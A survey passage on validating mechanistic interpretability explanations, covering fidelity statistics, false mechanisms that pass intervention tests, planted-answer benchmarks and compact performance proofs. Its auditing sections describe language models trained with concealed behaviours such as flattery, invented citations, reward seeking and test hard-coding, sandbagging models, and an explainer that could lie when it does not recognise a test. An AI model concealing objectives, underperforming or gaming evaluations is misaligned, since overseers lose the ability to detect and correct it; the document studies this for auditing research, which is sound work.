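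Most explainers write in English, so whoever translates an explanation such as "this head adds the first two numbers" into code must also be trusted. If the explainer writes the code itself, the tester no longer depends on a translation, but a pass is then evidence only for the code. A pass doesn't support an accompanying sentence such as "this component checks whether the user is being honest" unless the code actually computes that.

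### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The protocol produces an average over a sample of trials. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides the statistics to turn it into a claim with a known error rate. The method begins by stating exactly what the average refers to:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one trial, such as 1 if the network and the algorithm disagree and 0 if they agree. Fidelity is then 1 − θ. Changing Π, for example by swapping half the variables in each trial instead of a tenth, changes the population that the claim is about.

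Suppose the tester fixes the number of trials n in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average is within ε of θ with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of ±0.05 therefore requires about 740 trials, and ±0.01 requires about 18,400. The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each trial takes more compute on a larger network.

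The guarantee fails if the tester checks the results every hundred trials and stops as soon as they look good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that all contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the tester checks. A simple way to get them is to divide the permitted error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), so that the shares add up to δ. This makes the intervals wider, so a margin of ±0.05 now takes about 4,170 trials.

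Another method needs fewer trials. It treats each candidate value of θ as the odds in a game. One candidate might be that the network and the algorithm disagree in 10% of trials. A gambler who doubts this could bet on every trial, gaining 5% of their capital when the two agree and losing 45% when they disagree. If the candidate is right, the bet is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever multiplies their starting capital by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore reject the candidate once that happens. If the two always agree, this takes about 62 trials, since 1.05⁶² ≈ 20. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 64 trials to establish that an exact copy of a network had a fidelity of at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed 889.

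If an explainer submits many mechanisms, the simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of submissions. With 1,000 submissions and the number of trials fixed in advance, each mechanism then needs about 2,120 trials for a precision of ±0.05, up from about 740.

The tester can also search deliberately for failures. In each trial, the tester draws an intervention from Π with probability 1 − α and otherwise from a sampler that favours suspicious interventions, then weights the result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under this mixture. Suppose a suspicious kind of intervention makes up 1% of the population, the special sampler draws only that kind, and α is 0.3. This kind then appears in about 31% of trials, each with a weight of 0.033, while every other trial has a weight of 1.43. The tester sees many more suspicious cases, and the weighted average still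 estimates θ.

Asiaee first tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were simplified copies of the network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. In each trial, every retained unit had a probability p of taking its activation from a second image, in both the original and the copy. The table gives results for three kinds of copy with 256 units.

| How the copy was made | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Trials to establish 0.90 at p = 0.1, betting | The same, simpler method |
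|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merging units by learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keeping random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

The same copy has a fidelity of 0.99 or 0.69 depending on how severe the interventions are, so a score reported without Π is nearly meaningless. At p = 0.5, no copy with any units removed reached 0.90. The score at p = 0.5 also depended on how Asiaee measured disagreement. One setting gave 0.674 when he counted different answers and 0.578 when he compared the output probabilities. At p = 0.2 or below, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

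A sampler that learned from past failures needed more trials than random sampling did. To show that a poor copy had a fidelity below 0.70, it took a median of 118 trials, compared with 88 for random sampling. To show that a good copy was above 0.90, it took 3,800, compared with 1,217. But random sampling could easily find failures in these experiments, because the poor copy disagreed with the network in about 45% of trials and the good copy in about 8%. The experiments did not test rare failures, for which a targeted search should be most useful.

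The second test ran the sentences about Mary and John through GPT-2 small. Asiaee patched circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads and measured how much of the behaviour returned, limiting each recovery score to the range from 0 to 1. The 13-head circuit recovered 0.972 on average, and 102 trials were enough to establish that its average was above 0.90. The 3-head circuit recovered 0.964 on average and needed 110 trials to establish the same. Three heads are therefore enough to restore nearly all of the behaviour on these prompts, but the results don't establish what the other ten heads do, or whether an explanation that leaves them out is complete.

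Asiaee says that the method certifies an estimate, but not the choice of what to estimate. A narrow interval around a high score rules out luck in the sampling, but a false mechanism can still score highly across the whole population, and the average can hide failures on inputs missing from the sample.

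## How a false mechanism can pass an intervention test

A false mechanism can pass an intervention test without luck. Some false mechanisms fit every trial the tester could run, and others pass because of what the test leaves out or how it is scored.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough that they could test candidate explanations exhaustively. It has two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

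They removed the network's parts in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit together from layer to layer, and found 535.8 readings on average. They then started from two XOR algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

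That makes 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, and most of them contradict each other about which algorithm it runs or where. Only the 159 placements were tested with interchange interventions, so that is the relevant count here. The median number of placements rose from 8 to about 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, presumably because it left fewer parts of the network unused.

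Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network can use any explanation that works, even if it isn't the only one. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But an explainer who says that the network computes "A or B" first is making a more specific claim, and a perfect score does not support it if a contradictory claim scores just as well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

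### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The XOR experiment assigned each variable to particular neurons. When a variable is spread over many neurons, researchers look for a reversible map φ that gathers it into a few coordinates. To swap the variable, they apply φ to the activations from both runs, exchange those coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the results back to activations. Most studies use a linear φ, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

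Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens if φ can be any reversible function. Given any network and any algorithm for its task, some φ makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
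- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input exactly, φ can act as a lookup table that maps each input to the value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, φ can also select activations that lead to the required output, so the algorithm is in φ rather than in the network.

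The theorem only guarantees that such a φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one from data, using Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name to output. With a sufficiently complex φ, IIA was 100% even for models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it, does not cover them. With a linear φ, IIA came close to 100% only for the fully trained model.

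The learned φ had low IIA on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. A mechanism for choosing between two names should work for any names, so the low IIA showed that this mechanism was false.

Requiring φ to be linear would also have excluded it, but some networks probably encode some variables non-linearly, so a linear test could reject a true explanation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex φ may be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

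### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map with a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₁ varies with x but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

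Suppose a tester runs the network on 1 and copies in activations from a run on 5. Copying h₃ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Copying only the component along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, instead changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. The claim that the network uses v to carry x therefore passes, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the output in a normal run. The component along v varies with x only because h₁ does, and the patch converts that variation into a change in h₂.

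Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, plays almost no part in choosing between "Mary" and "John". At least three quarters of the dimensions of that layer's activations have no effect on anything later in the model. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the whole layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. By contrast, patching along a direction in the model's main stream of activations reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

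Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop the search method, dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction fail the test. In the three-unit network, the removal changes the h₃ direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

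That number depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. If the tester rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, the output is 5 again, but rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction v. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, which is better than the right direction's 1.8, so the check is useless in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would make v take the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so they consider the distinction real there.

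The reply is stronger on the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the disputed direction made the model output the other name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any structure. They also note that the logit measure can show a reduction of about 50% when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. In another experiment, they did change answers, making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues doubt that such directions would work for other facts.

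A test that required a high IIA would have rejected the direction in GPT-2, but not the one in the three-unit network. Passing the test in that network shows that patching along v changes the output, but it does not support an explainer's claim that the network normally carries x to the output along v.

### Errors that cancel

Makelov and colleagues point out that a dormant pathway can also be described as two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. A test can go wrong by changing both, too. Suppose two components contribute +2s and −2s to the output, where s is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and an explainer claims that neither component matters. Removing both leaves every output unchanged, so the claim passes, although removing either one alone would shift the output by 2.

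In causal scrubbing, if both components get their replacement activations from the same random input, their contributions are 2s′ and −2s′, which still cancel. If each gets them from its own random input, the sum is 2s′ − 2s″. This is +4 or −4 in half the trials, so the test shows that the claim is false.

The two components cancel on the tested inputs, but the mistake matters if one of them is inactive on a kind of input that the tester did not include. The other will then shift the output by 2, which the explanation does not account for. A simple remedy is to scrub a random subset of the supposedly irrelevant parts in each trial. With two components, the subset contains exactly one of them half the time.

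Errors can also cancel between inputs, because the usual scrubbing score compares average losses. Suppose the network's normal loss is 1 on every input, and scrubbing lowers it to 0.5 on half of them and raises it to 1.5 on the other half. The average is still 1, so the score for recovered performance is 100%, even though scrubbing changed the output on every input. Comparing the outputs on each input before averaging would reveal these changes.

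### Scores that depend on the method

Details of the procedure can decide the result in less obvious ways. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short Lean proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, and asked whether the two models shared a circuit. One measure takes the ten most used attention heads in each circuit and divides the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. The result was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give.

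However, many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the models, circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, about the same as a random baseline of 0.155.

The extracted circuits did contain information about the model, even though the overlap between heads was largely an artefact. In the sparse model, some components appeared in the circuits for combined proof steps but not in those for the simple steps. Ablating these components reduced accuracy on the combined steps from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple steps stayed above 99%.

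For the sentences about Mary and John, different heads can also appear necessary depending on whether researchers corrupt the prompt by swapping the names or by changing the sentence template. Sheng and Fu cite several studies from 2024, including one by Miller and colleagues, in which such choices changed the faithfulness scores of circuits. The severity of the intervention can matter just as much. In Asiaee's experiments on handwritten digits, an explainer who could choose mild swaps would have passed a threshold of 0.90 even with a random selection of units.

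### How much the explainer may choose

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. A statistical correction removed the false result in the salmon, but the paper traces many of the failures in interpretability to a deeper problem, *non-identifiability*, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

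The paper describes a test by three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a class ℰ of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how far a predicted result is from the actual one. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(actual result for q, result predicted by e)], with q drawn from μ

If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, then L is 1 − IIA. The explanation is identifiable if only one member of ℰ has the lowest error, counting members as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

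The false mechanisms above passed because the explainer had too much choice in ℰ or because μ contained too few kinds of question. With a flexible enough φ, ℰ contains a perfect fit for almost any network. If a test always removes two components together, no question in μ measures the effect of removing either one alone. An explainer that may also choose D, the prompts or the rule for ties can pick the combination that scores best.

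More trials can rule out false mechanisms that pass by luck, but not those that predict every swap correctly. Suppose an explainer can choose from a million mechanisms, and each false one makes a wrong prediction in at least 10% of swaps. The chance that any false mechanism gets through 160 random trials without an error is at most 1,000,000 × 0.9¹⁶⁰, or about 5%. But the 159 placements in the XOR network make no errors on any swap, so no number of trials can separate them.

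### Narrowing the choice

Limiting ℰ to linear maps would have excluded the perfect fits to untrained Pythia models, but not the misleading direction in the three-unit network, which is linear, or the XOR placements, which use individual neurons without any rotation. The limit should be set before the explainer starts, and readers should treat it as an assumption about how the network encodes information.

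Comparing the trained network with random ones takes little compute. The tester applies the whole procedure, including any search for φ, to copies of the network with random weights. If the explanation is false and the trained network is no different from the random ones in this respect, it has at most a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring higher than all B random copies. Twenty copies are therefore enough for the usual 5% threshold. This test would have exposed the complex maps that reached 100% on untrained models. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar, and it cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that both fit the trained network and fail on random ones.

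Testers should also hold back some inputs and some kinds of intervention. New names exposed the learned φ, but new inputs are not always enough. Makelov and colleagues' direction in GPT-2 still reduced the model's preference by 46.7% on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. A different kind of intervention, replacing the whole layer's activations, revealed the problem. Adding a new kind of intervention can reduce, but never increase, the number of explanations that fit perfectly, although nobody knows in advance which kind will distinguish two particular mechanisms.

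A second party can look for a rival mechanism that passes the same test, then for an intervention on which the two predict different outputs. For the network that adds three numbers, one well-chosen swap separated "x + y first" from "y + z first". If the rivals are only approximately right, the tester can run both on the same trials and measure the difference between their scores, which often varies less than either score. Asiaee compared two simplified copies of a network in this way and found a difference of 0.033. The margin of error was ±0.067 with the simpler statistical method and ±0.016 with the betting method, so only the betting method distinguished the difference from zero.

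If no intervention distinguishes between the rival explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the XOR network, that would mean listing 159 placements, which is accurate but of little use to someone who wants to know how the network works.

Failing to find a rival explanation is stronger evidence when the search was thorough and skilful. Lan and colleagues point out that peer reviewers had accepted two conflicting explanations of group arithmetic, both of which a later study found to be incomplete.

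## Trying explainers on networks whose answer is already known

When two proposed mechanisms pass the same intervention tests, a tester usually cannot look up which one is right unless they built the network. The tester can therefore plant a known structure or behaviour, ask an explainer to find it, and check the answer against the design. Researchers have done this with short pieces of code, small transformers that follow a program, and large language models that have a hidden behaviour. Some have instead checked explainers' answers against published human findings.

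### Functions with known code

The simplest version tests the explainer on functions built to resemble parts of trained networks. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 of them. The explainer cannot see a function's code. It chooses inputs, observes the outputs, and then describes the function in words or writes code that imitates it. There are 1,000 numeric functions, such as ax + b with added noise, and 1,000 string functions, such as reversing a word and then replacing a letter. In the rest, a language model imitates a neuron that responds to one or two concepts, or a component that recalls facts. Some functions have a planted exception. For example, one returns the capital of any country outside South America, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

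The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour and miss local details, and a simple marking scheme can miss the same details. The explainer's code g passes as a copy of a numeric function f if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. Suppose f(x) is |x|, except on one interval of length 20 where it stays close to 64. Code that returns |x| everywhere has an error of at most about 0.05, so it passes. For descriptions in words, a language model sees one input and output from the true function and two from other functions, and picks the pair that fits. The description "gives a country's capital" would pass whenever the example country lies outside South America. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore also ask the explainer to identify the exceptions in numeric and factual functions.

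### Transformers that follow a program

Testing explanations of a network's internal steps requires a network whose steps are already known. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, produces one by translating a program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations transformers can perform. But compiled weights don't look like those of trained networks, so InterpBench trains a new transformer to follow the compiled one, as Khan and colleagues explain. The training rewards the network for matching the program under interchange interventions and penalises it when components outside the intended circuit contribute. The finished network has weights and activations close to those of an ordinary transformer, and its designers still know what each component in the circuit does.

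For each position in a string, one of these networks outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a x", the outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. A component in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues used 84 InterpBench networks to build AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark for agents that explain circuits. They told their agent, HyVE, which 163 components to explain and gave it example inputs and outputs. HyVE had to choose one of five role tags for each component, describe the component's role, and work out the whole network's task. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower grade counted.

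| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The tags make the agents look better than they are. Since 72 of the 163 components are "mappers", an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. Qwen chose the right tag two thirds of the time, but its descriptions were mostly wrong. Identifying the task is also weak evidence that an agent understands the mechanism, because it may be able to guess the task from the example inputs and outputs. Gemini scored best on descriptions and tasks here, but it had done far worse than Claude and GPT-5.4 on the naturally trained Llama circuit.

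### Published findings as the answer key

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* took its reference answers from earlier studies of six circuits in ordinary language models. Its Claude-based agent had to describe each component's role and group components with the same role. A second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the roles the human researchers had reported.

The agent agreed with the humans fairly often. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, designing new prompts to test its hypotheses. But a baseline did about as well, in which Claude received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Perhaps the agent's extra experiments added little, or perhaps the marking missed what they added because it compared only the final answers. The marking was also coarse. In one circuit the humans had described only two roles,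 so a judge that matched descriptions at random would be right half the time.

The answer key also contained doubtful entries. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the head's highest attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the key.

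Memorisation was a further problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number along with their published roles. It had never mentioned recognising the circuit during the analysis. Most of its explanations avoided the original study's terminology, and some were wrong, so it was hard to tell from them that Claude knew the published roles. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary and John" networks out of their benchmark because of memorisation.

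To find out whether Claude was reciting the answer, the researchers corrupted its evidence. They replaced each experimental result with

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

where the shuffled version had the same numbers in a random order. If Claude relied only on memory, its accuracy should stay the same for every α. Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence at least in part. Below that level it hardly fell, which has two possible explanations. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may still have been able to see the original pattern through the noise.

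The same study proposes a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the next-token probabilities change. KQ means swapping the weights that determine where a head attends, and OV means swapping those that determine what it passes on. A group of heads is coherent if its members are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group.

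Across five circuits, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. Both the humans and the agent had therefore found some real structure. However, the score depends only on the grouping, so if an explainer swapped the descriptions of two groups, both would be false and the score would stay the same.

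### Language models with hidden behaviours

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

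Games with human players yield few results, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, used ten models and a single team of investigators, so it gives no detection rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent that can play any number of times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool or set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten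 final guesses described the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool or set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts and collect the responses. One of these tools, which made the tested model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

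One of these tools was the *activation oracle*, a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert the studied model's activations into the oracle's first layer and ask a question in ordinary language. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, the question is whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that oracles matched or exceeded other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. In AuditBench, adding an oracle improved on chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours. One of the largest gains was on a model that opposed AI regulation, where the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and 14 times with the oracle. But two of the prompting tools succeeded 15 times without looking inside the model.

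Several tools revealed useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent. In one of the standalone evaluations, a judge that already knew the hidden behaviour decided whether the tool's output pointed to it. The agent did not know what to look for, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe three ways in which it went wrong:

- It often ignored the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so.
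- Some tools distracted it. When researchers altered the activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.
- It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

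The scoring is also a weak test of soundness. An attempt counts as a success if one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are false, and someone given all ten would not know which to believe.

### Checking the planted answer

A planted answer is useful only if the network actually has the planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked this before testing their own method on AuditBench models. They decided in advance that a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% confidence interval for the increase over the original model's rate also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

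Only seven of the 13 models passed, and the failures included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them or favour Russian interests. If an explainer finds no flattery in a model that hardly flatters more than usual, the benchmark marks a reasonable answer as wrong. The check covered smaller versions of the models, based on Qwen3-14B and trained with example conversations and the stronger concealment method. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a less demanding test, checking that their Llama models all showed the behaviours more strongly than the untrained model.

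The training method can also affect how easy a behaviour is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A language model then tried to infer the quirk from an activation oracle's answers, and was right 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also used distillation, training new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. The new models showed the quirks about as often as the models they imitated, but the success rate fell to 16.3%. Changing only the order of the training data had little effect on the results, so the differences are unlikely to be due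 to chance.

A possible reason is that the first models learned from unnaturally written text, which left traces in their activations. The distilled models learned from a model's ordinary responses, so they would not have these traces. If so, part of the oracle's success on the first models came from detecting how they were trained.

Damage from training can have the opposite effect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 models that apply a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The original training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and their scores for chat quality and natural reasoning had dropped to 86% and 47% of the base model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method. One tool, which reads intermediate activations as if they were output words, recovered more of the rule from the models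 whose general abilities had improved most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can fail on a planted case because the planting harmed the model.

### From planted to natural behaviour

How useful all these trials are depends on whether success carries over to behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts and investigated its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a line of code produced random numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B misread the range as 2 to 9. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

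Such experiments provide known answers about an ordinary model's behaviour, but not about its internal steps. Karvonen and colleagues used them to test three interpretability tools that had done well in auditing games: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted, with and without one of the tools, whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the studied model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

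This is probably because a planted quirk stands out. If a model's activations suggest submarines while it is answering a question about gardening, an auditor has an obvious clue. A natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, and details of the prompt are expected to appear in the activations anyway. The auditor needs to know whether a particular detail caused the behaviour, and the tools rarely showed this. The autoencoder's texts explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

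The study does not show that circuit-level methods would fail, because the predictor could read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. The study also concerns causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and a tool that doesn't help with those might still help to find a hidden objective. But it does show that success in auditing games does not guarantee usefulness on natural behaviour.

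### What a success rate covers

On AgenticInterpBench, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tag for 79% of 163 components. If these components were drawn independently from a larger collection of similar ones, 79% would be a reasonable estimate of HyVE's accuracy on the rest of the collection, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Readers cannot tell from this figure which answers are wrong. The figure also does not mean that HyVE has a 79% chance of being right about a component in an ordinary language model, because that component comes from a different population.

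Each AuditBench tool had 56 × 16 = 896 attempts, but they covered only 14 behaviours, all in versions of one base model. Repeated attempts make the results for those behaviours more precise but give little evidence about other behaviours. Planted cases are therefore better suited to comparing explainers and exposing their typical mistakes than to predicting how they will perform on new behaviours, provided that the comparison covers several ways of planting.

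Even the average is unreliable if the explainer recognises the test. AuditBench's 14 behaviours are public, and its models all use the fictitious name PRISM-4. An explainer that knew the list could submit ten of the 14 at random, without examining the model, and succeed in 10/14, or 71%, of attempts, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than the list, but newer models may have seen it in training. A misleading explainer could also answer honestly whenever it recognised a test and lie about other models. Claude did not mention that it had memorised the circuit, which suggests that a tester might not notice.

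A tester can make recognition harder by planting new, secret behaviours for every trial and mixing the altered models with ordinary ones. This works only if the explainer cannot tell the two apart, and the traces left by narrow training may reveal which models were altered. Distilled models would probably work better, since their quirks are harder to detect.

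## Turning an explanation into a proof of performance

Nobody can look up the mechanism of an ordinary network, but its accuracy on a well-defined task is a mathematical fact that anyone could establish by running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A good explanation should allow a proof of the network's accuracy that takes far fewer steps than running every input.

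### A program that returns a guaranteed bound

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the method as a verifier program V(θ, e), which takes the network's weights θ and an explanation e and returns a number b. The theorem is that

accuracy of the network on D ≥ b

where D is the input distribution. Gross and colleagues build the explanation into the program itself. Each of their proof strategies consists of a program that computes b from the weights, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

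Suppose an explainer claims that one component of the network contributes nothing. The program must calculate from the weights how much the component could reduce performance, and assume the full reduction, rather than leave the component out. This barely lowers the bound if the claim is true. A false claim lowers it more, perhaps to zero, but it remains a correct lower bound, so the explainer need not be trusted. Gross and colleagues compare this method to ablation with the worst possible replacement value.

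The trusted base contains the program, the general argument and the computer's arithmetic. Gross and colleagues wrote the argument on paper, though a proof assistant such as Lean could check it. The argument is about exact numbers, while the network and the program both use rounded ones, a gap they left for later work.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Their test case is a transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and only 8,320 weights. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

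There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running them all takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, which a computer can do in about a minute. Running every input of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

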